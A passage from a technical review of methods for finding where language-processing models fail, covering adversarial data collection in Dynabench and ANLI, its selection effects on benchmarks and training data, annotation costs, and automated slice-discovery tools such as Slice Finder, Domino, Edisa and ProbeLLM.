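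The 33.24% rate for NLI and the rate for question answering probably describe only the newest round of each task, because neither is consistent with the full set of examples. *Adversarial NLI* had a validated error rate of 9.52% over its three rounds, which supply all but about 1,000 of the 170,294 NLI examples. Even if every new example had been a validated error, the combined rate would be only about 10%. In question answering, about 36,000 of the 36,406 examples seem to come from *Beat the AI*, which kept only questions that the model got wrong. If the rates do describe only the newest rounds, they come from roughly 1,000 and 400 examples, and the NLI rate doesn't mean that NLI models had become easier to fool.

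All four tasks have answers that software can compare with a label or a highlighted phrase. Free text from a model is harder to judge. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) describes one solution, which is to ask the person who wrote the example whether the model's answer was correct. If that person earns a bonus for fooling the model, other people need to check their judgement.

### What became of Dynabench

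At first, adding a task to Dynabench took months of programming. In September 2021, Facebook AI (2021) announced that researchers could create their own tasks with only a short configuration file. By the following year, Thrush and colleagues counted 24 tasks, 5,595 crowdworkers and 559,229 examples. Some of the newer tasks didn't involve fooling a model. For example, the organisers of a translation competition used the platform to evaluate and rank entries, but collected no data there.

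Facebook then handed the platform over to MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks for AI hardware and software. MLCommons planned to use it for DataPerf, a competition in which researchers try to improve datasets instead of models, and later combined the two projects in one working group. MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* describes Dynabench as the basis of the group's benchmarking and still lists adversarial collection among its methods. But MLCommons' *Data-centric ML Research Working Group* lists finding long-term funding and deciding how to manage Dynabench as a product among the group's goals. It is unclear how many people, if any, were still using Dynabench to fool models in 2026.

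## What examples that fooled a model can be used for

Examples that fooled a model can help to diagnose its faults, rank it against other models or train a better one. Dynabench's founders hoped for all three. But every example was selected because some model failed on it, and this affects each use differently.

### Sorting ANLI's errors by type of reasoning

Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, sorted all 3,200 development examples from *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI) by the reasoning they require. One linguist devised 40 tags and spent several hundred hours applying them. An example got a tag only if a person would need that kind of reasoning to find the label, so a hypothesis didn't count as numerical just because it mentioned a date.

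A second expert tagged 200 of the examples and agreed with the first on 92% of decisions about broad tags and 75% about narrower ones. The paper compares both figures with a chance level of 50%, but chance agreement is that low only for tags that fit about half of the examples. If two people each gave a tag to a random 10% of examples, they would agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. The broad tags are common enough for 92% to be a good result. The 75% is hard to interpret, so the findings about narrower tags are less certain.

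Numerical reasoning was needed in 40.8% of the examples in round 1, 38.5% in round 2 and 20.3% in round 3. (For round 3, Nie and colleagues had given 10% in their table of results but 17% in their text, which is closer to the full count.) Williams and colleagues suggest that the slight fall in round 2 may have come from training the model on round 1's examples. The larger fall in round 3 seems to have come mainly from the new kinds of passage. In their breakdown by type of text, the numerical tag fits 39.7% of the examples based on Wikipedia and only 3.5% of those based on fiction, and the share for Wikipedia passages hardly changed over the three rounds.

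A constant share of the errors doesn't mean that the models failed to improve with numbers, because errors of all kinds became rarer. Multiplying the share by the validated error rate gives a rough count of numerical errors per 100 hypotheses:

| Wikipedia passages | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors that are numerical | 40.8% | 38.5% | about 40% |
| Validated error rate | 18.33% | 8.07% | 6.92% |
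| Numerical errors per 100 hypotheses | 7.5 | 3.1 | 2.8 |

Workers therefore found fewer numerical errors in the later models, but other errors declined about as steeply, so there is no sign that training helped with numbers in particular.

Williams and colleagues also looked for the hardest kinds of reasoning by measuring how much probability each model gave to the right label. The best was a RoBERTa model from the group that workers had tried to fool in round 3:

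| Type of reasoning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, dates and ages | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Basic logic, such as negation and comparison | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Working out who or what a word refers to | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Wordplay, changed word order and implied meaning | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Outside knowledge and plausibility | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

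Numerical examples have the highest overall average, shown in the last column, but the lowest score in round 3. About three quarters of them come from rounds 1 and 2, when the workers were trying to fool other models, and this model had also trained on data from those rounds. The overall average therefore partly reflects which round the examples came from. Anyone who uses such a dataset to find a model's weak spots should compare types of reasoning within a round, and preferably within one type of text.

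### What a hypothesis-only probe finds in ANLI

Researchers can also use the examples to check whether adversarial collection removes the clues that made SNLI easy. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on hypotheses alone and compared it with a version given both sentences. Random guessing gives 33% accuracy on ANLI.

| RoBERTa | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences, all training data | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% |
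| Hypothesis only, all training data | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% | 71.4% |
| Hypothesis only, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% | 71.8% |

Adversarial NLI concluded that hypothesis-only models do poorly on ANLI's test sets. This is true relative to SNLI, and the last row shows that SNLI's clues are useless on ANLI. That is expected, because the models in the loop had learned those clues, and a hypothesis they classified correctly could not enter the test set. But a probe trained on ANLI's own training data beats guessing by 9 to 16 points, so the workers left some new clues.

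In rounds 2 and 3, the full model is only about two points better than the probe. To check whether poor training data could be the reason, Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on ANLI alone. It scored about 86% on MultiNLI, so the data were good enough to learn the task from. They attribute the small gap to the difficulty of the test sets. Those sets consist of examples that similar models got wrong when given the premises, so the gap doesn't mean that the full model ignores the premises.

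### Why the model in the loop scores zero

The BERT model that workers tried to fool in round 1 was 86.7% accurate on MultiNLI but scores 0.0% on that round's test set, which is worse than guessing. It scores zero only because Nie and colleagues built the test set from that model's errors alone.

The effect on other models is less obvious. For any model M, the score on such a test set is

1 − (errors that M shares with the model in the loop) ÷ (all errors of the model in the loop).

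Errors that only M makes don't appear in this formula. Suppose, with invented numbers, that workers write 1,000 valid hypotheses against model A:

| | Errors in all 1,000 | Errors shared with A | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Score on A's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, in the loop | 200 | 200 | 80% | 0% |
| Model B | 200 | 150 | 80% | 25% |
| Model C | 250 | 50 | 75% | 75% |

Model C ranks first by 50 points even though it is the worst of the three. Bowman and Dahl (2021) made this criticism in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warning that researchers could top a leaderboard with a model that is different from the model in the loop but no better, for example by avoiding any data used to train the model in the loop.

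ANLI's own results show signs of this. Nie and colleagues trained three models on the same data, one of them based on XLNet, a rival design to BERT and RoBERTa:

| | Round 1, against BERT | Round 2, against RoBERTa | Round 3, against RoBERTa | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 86.0% |
| XLNet | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 89.6% |
| RoBERTa | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |

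RoBERTa leads BERT by 5 points on MultiNLI and by 16 on the examples that fooled BERT, but by less than 1 on those that fooled RoBERTa. XLNet, which wasn't used to collect any of the examples, comes first in rounds 2 and 3. With 1,000 to 1,200 test examples per round, its lead of under 2 points in round 2 could be chance, but its lead of almost 4 in round 3 is less likely to be. These models date from 2019, but any test set made from one model's errors can make that model look worse relative to others.

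Bowman and Dahl also objected that if the model in the loop already has a skill, examples of that skill drop out of the test set, so a new model that lacks it is not penalized. They argue that collecting a model's failures is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark, and would rather improve ordinary test sets. But an ordinary test set must be very large to detect small improvements in models that are already highly accurate. They estimate that a few thousand examples are enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81%, but that detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. An adversarial set avoids this problem by leaving out the easy examples.

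Selecting a model's errors for a test set also raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer recorded, and that a model answers 80% of the other 970 correctly. The test set then includes the 194 questions that the model got wrong and nearly all of the 30 mislabeled ones, because a correct answer to those is counted as an error. Wrong labels make up about 13% of this set, compared with 3% of the original questions.

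This may have happened with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Riemer and Peter (2026) explain in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* that the exam's makers rejected questions that leading models could answer, so the first scores were bound to be low. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* reports that 16 of 99 physics questions reviewed closely had recorded answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Some of those mistakes would have occurred without the filter, because the questions are hard to check. ANLI did better, probably because other workers had checked each example. The linguist in *ANLIzing* disagreed with only about 3% of the labels.

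### Dynabench's replies

Kiela and colleagues anticipated several of these objections. If the test data depend too much on the model in the loop, they recommend using several models with different designs. They would score every model on all earlier rounds, perhaps giving older rounds less weight, and on good ordinary test sets, to catch models that lose old skills. They also suggest combining ordinary examples, preferably from natural sources, with examples that fooled a model, to cover both average and worst cases.

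Using several models helps if they fail in different ways. Models of the same design add little variety. Williams and colleagues, for example, found a correlation of 0.70 between the predictions of the RoBERTa models from rounds 2 and 3. Keeping examples from earlier rounds doesn't remove the selection effect, because each round has its own. Adding ordinary examples is the most direct remedy, since it brings back the skills that the filter removed and lets every model make its own errors.

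Kiela and colleagues admit that they cannot account for models that don't yet exist. They assume, without any guarantee, that a varied group of good models will be a reasonable substitute. Bowman and Dahl suggest a fairer adversarial contest, in which people try to fool each competing model separately and the organisers compare how hard it was. No model is then tested on examples made from another model's mistakes. The contest would have to be repeated for every new model, so Bowman and Dahl see it as an occasional addition to ordinary tests.

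### A randomised study of training data

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested whether training a model on examples it fails on corrects its failures. The study randomly assigned 741 crowdworkers to write questions that would fool a BERT model, questions that would fool ELECTRA (another model of the time), or questions with no model present. All three groups saw the same passages, the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles, and wrote five questions for each. Everyone received the same base pay, and workers trying to fool a model received another 15 cents for each question that did.

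The researchers then built three training sets of equal size for each model. If k of the five questions on a passage had fooled BERT, they put

- those k questions in the "fooled" set,
- k questions picked at random from the same five in the "random" set, whether or not they had fooled BERT, and
- k questions from the workers without a model in the "ordinary" set.

Each set had about 11,300 training questions for BERT and 14,600 for ELECTRA. The random set makes it possible to separate the effect of asking people to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the questions that fooled it.

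The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each of the BERT sets. The first three columns are for questions that *Beat the AI* collected against three models. The last column is the average over 12 other question-answering datasets, calculated from the published scores.

| Training set | Against RoBERTa | Against BERT | Against BiDAF | 12 outside datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
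| Fooled | 21.9% | 30.2% | 46.3% | 38.0% |
| Random | 21.3% | 31.3% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Ordinary | 12.8% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 43.9% |

Training RoBERTa on questions that had fooled BERT, rather than on ordinary questions, raised its scores on the adversarial test sets by 9.1, 9.3 and 6.2 points, according to the paper's text, though the scores in its table imply 10.2 for the second gain. But it lowered RoBERTa's scores on 11 of the 12 outside datasets. A BERT model also did significantly better on 9 of the 12 when trained on ordinary questions.

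When trained on the random set, RoBERTa did about as well on adversarial questions as when trained on the fooled set, and it lost only 1.3 points on the outside datasets, compared with 5.9 for the fooled set. Most of the harm therefore came from throwing away the questions that BERT could answer. Kaushik and colleagues likewise suggest that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding.

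The kinds of question in each set help to explain this. In the development data for BERT, the ordinary set has 148 questions that begin with "when", the random set 103 and the fooled set only 50. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers who wanted the bonus asked about other things, and the filter removed most of the date questions they still wrote. A model trained on the fooled set therefore sees few questions about dates. Bowman and Dahl described the same loss of skills in test sets, but in training data it harms the model as well as the measurement.

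DROP was the only outside dataset on which RoBERTa benefited from the fooled set, with its score rising from 24.4% to 34.1%. DROP's makers had also collected it adversarially, and many of its questions involve calculation. Workers trying to fool BERT also asked more questions that needed numerical reasoning. A few asked puzzles about the passage itself, such as what number is one less than the largest number in it, though the instructions ruled out questions about the passage's structure.

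Mixing in other data didn't fully solve the problem. RoBERTa averaged 46.6% on the outside datasets after training on the 23,100 questions that Kaushik and colleagues had started with. Adding the ordinary set raised the average to 47.7% and adding the random set raised it to 47.0%, but adding the fooled set lowered it to 42.2%.

Nie and colleagues had reported better results. When they replaced part of RoBERTa's SNLI and MultiNLI training data with an equal amount of ANLI data, its accuracy on round 2 rose from 26.1% to 42.9%, while its SNLI and MultiNLI scores hardly changed. ANLI's training data include the hypotheses that the model classified correctly, so they resemble the random set more than the fooled set. The tests also differed, because Nie and colleagues measured the side effects on datasets that were still in the training mix.

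### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of examples. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) studied what happens over many rounds. To make this affordable, they limited the task to ten paragraphs from old books and two labels, entailed or not entailed. Three groups of workers each wrote 550 hypotheses a day for 20 rounds. One group wrote without a model, one tried to fool the same model throughout, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

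For the test, three of the researchers and five outside specialists wrote 1,000 hypotheses about the same paragraphs without using a model. This avoids the selection effect, so the scores compare the three methods fairly.

Training on ordinary data worked better for the first four rounds, but then its benefit levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on examples written against the updated model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. The best model reached 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. The examples also helped a newer model, ALBERT, though by less. It reached 85.8% with them and 83.1% with ordinary data.

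Wallace and colleagues attribute the advantage to variety. Workers who faced the updated model wrote hypotheses that were longer, more complex and less alike. The paper also reports fewer artifacts in this group's data, on which a hypothesis-only model scored 69.7%, compared with 75.4% on ordinary data. Part of that gap comes from the balance of the labels. Always answering "not entailed" would score 54.6% on this group's data and 58.5% on ordinary data, so the hypothesis-only model beat that baseline by about 15 and 17 points, respectively.

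The two studies seem to disagree, but they differ in ways that could account for most of it:

| | Kaushik and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1 | 20 |
| Training examples per passage | about 3 | about 700 |
| Examples that failed to fool the model | Left out of the fooled set | Kept |
| Main test | Other datasets | New hypotheses on the same paragraphs |

Ordinary workers probably ran out of new ideas after writing so many examples on each paragraph, while the others had to find new ones to fool a model that kept improving. Repetition is much less of a problem with three questions per passage. Wallace and colleagues also kept every hypothesis that passed the label check, and Kaushik and colleagues' random set suggests that this is the safer choice.

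The studies largely agree about performance on unfamiliar data. When Wallace and colleagues tested their models on HANS and MultiNLI, all three methods gave about the same accuracy as the starting model. Twenty rounds of adversarial examples improved the model on the ten paragraphs, with no measurable benefit elsewhere. The same effort spread over thousands of paragraphs might produce a more general improvement, but results from ten paragraphs can't establish that.

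### Easy questions that some model missed

Current models rarely fail on simple questions, but researchers still build tests from those failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 prompts that most people would find easy. In one, the model must count the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

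Google DeepMind built Humanity's First Exam from seed questions, each of which had to make at least one of five models err at least once in four tries. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the exam has 136 families of questions, each with a seed and three variations in wording, objects or layout.

The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and across the variations, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Some drop is inevitable under stricter scoring, because a model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random will give four right answers in a row only 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). The stricter score is still more relevant to a company that wants to run a task thousands of times without checking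 each result.

The selection is much milder than in ANLI. One mistake by one of five models was enough to admit a seed, so no model is guaranteed to score zero, and the variations did not have to fool any model. The panel's models, which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are also older than the best ones tested. Even so, a model that scores 97% probably errs on fewer than 3% of the easy questions people ask, because the selection excluded questions that all five models always answered correctly.

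The filter also affects the diagnosis. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but that share depends on how many visual questions the exam contains, and the filter kept seeds only where the panel had made mistakes. Error rates for each type of question would be better evidence.

*HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test of visual perception, gives such rates. Before GPT-6 Astra was added to the results, eight models had each attempted the test's 2,876 items three times. All eight failed every attempt on 16.0% of all items and on 61.8% of counting items. A failure shared by eight models is unlikely to be a quirk of one of them, so counting is a much better candidate for a failure mode than a single question that fooled one model once.

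## What the methods cost and what automated slice discovery saves

A partial-input probe is probably the cheapest of the four manual methods, because anyone with a labelled dataset can run it without annotators. Adversarial data collection is usually the most expensive, since it needs many writers, people to check their work and a live model.

| Method | Who does the work | Reported time or money | What grows cheaply | What does not |
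|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading errors | One or two people who know the task | Several hundred hours for one linguist to apply 40 tags to 3,200 ANLI examples | Counting, once a query can find more cases | Reading, and agreeing on categories |
| Partial-input probe | One programmer | No annotators | The number of datasets tested | Finding out whether a full model uses the clues |
| Behavioural tests | People who know the task and its users | About five hours for Microsoft's team to devise roughly 30 tests | Cases per template | Ideas for tests, and checking the labels |
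| Adversarial collection | Many writers and checkers | About $50,000 for the randomised study by Kaushik and colleagues | The number of writers | Errors per attempt, which fall as models improve |

Prices are hard to compare because researchers often leave them out. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing. The papers gave the number of labelled items for 86% of the tasks, but they often omitted the pay, and they described the annotators' training for only 19%.

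### What people paid for examples that fool a model

Kiela and colleagues asked the makers of three NLI datasets what they had spent. Writing and checking an example cost about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MultiNLI and close to $1.00 for ANLI. At those prices, SNLI's 20,000 checked examples cost about $10,000 and MultiNLI's 40,000 about $26,000. ANLI's higher price paid for a different kind of example, since an SNLI example only had to be correct, whereas ANLI's test examples also had to fool a model. Kiela and colleagues expect the price to rise with each round of adversarial collection, but they hope the resulting datasets will stay difficult for longer, which could make them better value.

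Kaushik and colleagues spent about $50,000 over seven months, including pilot studies. Of the 984 crowdworkers who took part, 741 wrote questions. Workers in the pilots needed two to three minutes to write five questions, so the researchers paid 75 cents per set of five to reach $15 an hour. Base pay for the 150,000 questions they collected comes to about $22,500, and the 15-cent bonuses for the roughly 31,000 questions in the "fooled" datasets add about $4,700. That leaves up to $23,000 for other expenses, such as the pilots and the checkers, although the checkers saw only about a fifth of the questions.

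### The cost of one validated error

Suppose that each attempt to fool a model costs w and that checking one apparent error costs v. Let e be the share of attempts that fool the model and c the share of those that the checkers confirm. For every 100 attempts, the organisers pay 100 × w to the writers and 100 × e × v to the checkers, and they get 100 × e × c validated errors. One validated error therefore costs

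(w + e × v) ÷ (e × c).

With invented prices of $0.20 per attempt and $0.15 per check, and the rates that Nie and colleagues measured for ANLI, this gives

- round 1: (0.20 + 0.2968 × 0.15) ÷ 0.1833 ≈ $1.33
- round 2: (0.20 + 0.1659 × 0.15) ÷ 0.0807 ≈ $2.79

The cost more than doubles even with pay held constant. If the checkers had confirmed 62% of the apparent errors in round 2, as they did in round 1, instead of 49%, the cost would have been $2.19. So about three fifths of the increase comes from the model making fewer apparent errors, and the rest from the checkers confirming a smaller share of them. The real increase was probably larger, because Nie and colleagues raised the pay as the rounds became harder.

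In round 2, writing accounts for $2.48 of the $2.79 cost. Checking accounts for only the other 11%, so it makes little sense to save money by checking less carefully.

Labelling a random sample also finds a model's errors, and each one costs the price of a label divided by the model's error rate. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid crowdworkers $416 to label 5,000 German TikTok comments, or 8.3 cents per comment. At that price, finding an error costs about $1.04 if the model is wrong 8% of the time and $8.30 if it is wrong 1% of the time. Paying people to fool a model therefore makes the most sense when the model is already accurate.

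### Labour and expertise

More money pays for more attempts and more checks, but testers may still not know what to try. In the CheckList study, people given a list of skills found more than twice as many bugs in two hours as people without one. Chung and colleagues point out that machine learning practitioners may not know a subject well enough to name all the important slices in advance, even after spending a long time with the data.

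Kiela and colleagues predicted that linguists skilled at probing models would become essential, because crowdworkers were fooling models less and less often. For hate speech, they had already hired and trained analysts instead of paying crowdworkers. After four rounds, the retrained model scored 94% on HateCheck, better than the models that Röttger and colleagues had tested. The study had no crowdworkers for comparison, so the gain may not be due to the analysts' training alone.

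Deciding what the right label is also takes expertise. Hakimi and colleagues wanted to know whether a comment was hostile to immigrants rather than critical of immigration policy. When they asked this as a single question in a pilot, the annotators hardly agreed (Fleiss' kappa was 0.175). They then split the question in two, asking first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Agreement rose to moderate, and most of the remaining disagreement was over the second question.

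An expert then relabelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88% of them, and on 96% of those the crowd had labelled unanimously. An expert with only a few hours should therefore probably relabel the comments that divided the crowd.

Expert labels can be expensive. Kunilovskaya and colleagues had 12 researchers and students describe 72 annotation tasks in 26 categories. At least two people worked on each paper and discussed their disagreements. The team put the cost at about €6,300, or €88 per task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then did the same for the 2,667 tasks in the main study for €8,300, or about €3 per task. It matched the agreed labels 80% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other. The team needed the expert labels to check that the model was accurate enough to use.

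### Slice Finder: searching the columns of a table

The manual methods depend on someone noticing or guessing what the errors have in common. Automated slice discovery tries to find this with software. It usually represents each example in a form that software can compare, groups the examples taking the model's errors into account, and then describes each group.

Slice Finder, the system by Chung and colleagues, works on tables, where the columns already represent the examples. It defines a slice by one or more column values, such as "education = doctorate", so every slice comes with its own description. The search has four steps:

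1. Divide columns of numbers into ranges, such as ages 20 to 29.
2. For each value of each column, compare the model's average loss on the examples that have it with its average loss on all the others. (The loss measures how little probability the model gave to the right answers. It is 0 for a perfect model and 0.69 for one that always gives two options equal odds.)
3. Report the slice if the difference is statistically significant and large enough.
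4. Otherwise, add a second condition, such as "and country = Germany", and test again.

The second part of step 3 uses the effect size, which compares the difference in loss with how much the loss varies between examples:

effect size = √2 × (loss in the slice − loss outside it) ÷ √(variance in the slice + variance outside it).

Chung and colleagues describe a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Its loss is 0.35 on all 30,000 people but 0.56 on the 400 with doctorates, an effect size of 0.33. For the 20,000 men, the loss is 0.41 and the effect size 0.28. If the user sets the minimum effect size at 0.3, the software reports the people with doctorates but not the men. At 0.25, it reports both groups. The user can move a slider to see how the list changes. The software also adjusts for the large number of slices it tests.

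A collection of texts has few useful columns. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* looked at the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site where developers share evaluations. Almost all of their slices relied on existing information, such as the language of a text, or on simple calculations, such as its length. But according to the paper, simple programs would struggle to select four of the eight kinds of error that Naik and colleagues had suspected in NLI models, and 32 of the 41 skills tested in CheckList. A search through the available columns would therefore miss much of what researchers look for.

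### Domino: grouping images by similarity and error

Domino, by Eyuboglu and colleagues, doesn't need columns. One of its motivating examples is a model that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays. Other researchers had found that such models rely on chest drains, which doctors use to treat the condition, and so often miss patients who haven't been treated yet. Nobody had recorded which X-rays showed a drain, so Slice Finder would have had no column to search.

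Domino has three steps:

1. **Represent.** A separate model, such as CLIP for photographs, turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. It does the same for text, and gives an image and a fitting description similar embeddings.
2. **Group.** A statistical model sorts the images into groups whose members have similar embeddings, the same correct label and the same predicted label. A setting determines how much the labels count compared with the embeddings.
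3. **Describe.** The software averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. It then picks the phrase with the closest match from a list of thousands.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 cases in which they knew which slice of the data the model failed on. In some cases they made one kind of image rare in the training data, and in others they linked the label to an unrelated feature or corrupted the labels of one group. Domino found 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Domino also describes slices in words, and for photographs its top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

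All the cases used photographs, chest X-rays or recordings of brain activity, so the 36% may not apply to text. The slices most like annotation artifacts are those in which the label was correlated with an unrelated feature. For slices of this kind in photographs, simply grouping the images by correct and predicted label worked better than Domino's second step.

Every case contained a slice to find, and Domino missed it in almost two thirds of them. If it finds no failure modes in a model, that is only weak evidence that there are none. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could give developers a false sense of security, and advise them to keep using ordinary test sets.

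### A version for text

Hua and colleagues adapted the idea to text in a system called Edisa. It uses the model's own embeddings of labelled held-out examples. It also records by how much each prediction missed. Suppose a model has to judge whether a sentence is grammatical and gives "grammatical" a probability of 0.9 and "ungrammatical" 0.1. If the sentence is ungrammatical, the right answer is (0, 1) and the error distance is

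(0, 1) − (0.9, 0.1) = (−0.9, 0.9).

Edisa sorts the examples into up to 128 groups by embedding, prediction and error distance, and marks the groups with low accuracy as error slices. One error pattern in the grammar data was that the model accepted sentences with misused prepositions, such as "It is Kim on whom Sandy relies on". To describe a slice, the software checks which of 38 features, such as negation or sentence length, are significantly more common inside it than outside. People chose these features, so the software can't identify a cause that isn't on their list.

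Hua and colleagues then used Edisa to flag new, unlabelled examples that fell into an error slice, and counted how many of these the model got wrong. The table gives averages over nine datasets.

| How the examples were chosen | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edisa | 63.3% | 57.0% | 51.2% |
| Domino | 50.7% | 46.7% | 37.7% |
| The model's least confident answers | 51.3% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
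| At random | 31.2% | 31.6% | 18.1% |

Domino did no better than a list of the model's least confident answers, which takes almost no effort to produce. Edisa did better but flagged few examples. On the grammar dataset, it picked out 38 of 1,043 test sentences, and BERT had got 24 of those wrong. If BERT's error rate on the full test set was close to the 21.9% in the random sample, it made about 228 errors, and Edisa found roughly a tenth of them.

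Edisa also needs a lot of labelled data. Hua and colleagues recommend at least twice as many labelled examples as there are in the test set, or about 2,100 for the grammar task. At 8.3 cents each, the price Hakimi and colleagues paid, these would cost about $170, and more if the labelling requires a linguist. Edisa can save someone from reading through the errors, but someone still has to label the data.

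### Whether the slices lead people to real failures

A discovered slice is only useful if someone can tell from it where the model fails. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could do this for a model that detects objects in photographs. They recruited 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning and showed each of them 12 groups of 20 photos. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and the rest were errors picked at random. For each group, the students described the kind of photo they thought the model did badly on, such as "broccoli on pizza".

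To check each description, the researchers collected up to 40 photos that matched it and ran the model on them. They called a description correct if the model's accuracy on these photos was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical photos of the same object. They left out 44 of the 180 descriptions because they couldn't find 15 matching photos for each.

| Source of the photos | Correct descriptions | Cost per correct description |
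|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | $4.76 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | $3.40 |
| Domino | 73% | $2.28 |

Each student received a $20 gift card for 12 descriptions, or $1.67 per description. The costs in the last column are that $1.67 divided by the share of descriptions that were correct. By this measure, Domino halves the cost of a correct description. PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors could be due to chance.

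This is good evidence that slice discovery can save labour, but the costs don't include checking the descriptions. The researchers had to search for matching photos and confirm them by hand. Without this step, a developer using Domino would not know which 27% of the descriptions were wrong. The saving may also be smaller for text, since people can take in 20 photos much faster than 20 passages with questions.

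Students couldn't easily have spotted the wrong descriptions, because fitting most of the photos didn't make a description more likely to be correct. Of all the descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups, 61% were correct, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of a group's 20 photos. Johnson and colleagues suggest that because the software looks for errors, it picks out the photos in a category that the model got wrong, even if the model gets most of the others right. Someone who reads only errors by hand also misses the similar cases that the model gets right.

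Three students described each group. All three gave the same description for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, and they gave three different descriptions for 30% of the groups. So the failure mode identified from a group still depends on who examines it, much as the error categories for BiDAF did when ten experts tried to reproduce them.

### Asking a person about a few examples

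Active slice discovery, the procedure by Zhang and colleagues, starts from a few examples that a person has labeled as inside or outside a slice. The software trains a simple classifier on a language model's embeddings of these examples, and the person then labels the example on which the classifier is least certain. The software retrains the classifier with the new label and repeats the process.

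Zhang and colleagues tested this on online comments already labelled for attributes such as whether they mentioned women or had drawn a "disagree" reaction. These labels stood in for the person's answers. On the "disagree" slice, the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 labels (2%). A simpler one, which needed little tuning, reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels (8%). On several slices, 2% to 10% of the labels were enough. Slices with recognisable vocabulary, such as comments about Christians, needed only a few hundred labels. For "disagree" and "sad", some versions hardly improved with up to 1,000.

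These accuracies may be less impressive than they look, because the majority baseline is high for a small slice. Zhang and colleagues also knew in advance which slices they were looking for. The study therefore shows how little effort it takes to collect the rest of a slice with software once someone has recognised it, which saves less work than discovering the slice automatically would.

Cheap labels from language models may make even this saving less important. Labelling all 12,504 comments by hand at 8.3 cents each would cost about $1,040, and labelling 250 would cost $21. But Hakimi and colleagues paid only about 0.1 cents per label for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and at that price labelling every comment would cost about $12.50. They also found that choosing uncertain examples was not reliably better than choosing at random, though their comments had already been filtered for the topic of immigration.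 Active slice discovery would still be useful for a slice that a person can recognise but can't yet describe, because labelling with a language model requires written instructions.

### Recent work on language models and agents

Domino and Edisa search a fixed dataset, while ProbeLLM, by Huang and colleagues, writes its own questions and so can look for failures that such a dataset doesn't contain. It starts with questions from an existing benchmark and has a language model write new ones, either on topics not yet covered or as variations on a question that the tested model got wrong. The model writing the questions can search the web and run code to establish the right answer. ProbeLLM spends more of its budget on the questions whose variations have led to the most errors, but still tries some that it has explored less.

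To group the failures, ProbeLLM combines each question with GPT-5.2's description of what went wrong. Without the description, the groups would mostly reflect topics. A language model then describes each group's failure mode after seeing a few typical failures and some at the group's edge, each paired with a similar question that the tested model answered correctly. These pairs help it avoid describing the failure mode too broadly, the mistake many of the students in Johnson's study made.

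Huang and colleagues tested 12 models. In the search that started from MMLU questions, GPT-4o mini failed 65% of the questions and Grok 4.1 Fast failed 47%. The search was designed to find failures, so these are not ordinary error rates. The method works only for questions with a definite answer that software can check, so a developer can't use it to find out whether a chatbot's replies are patronising.

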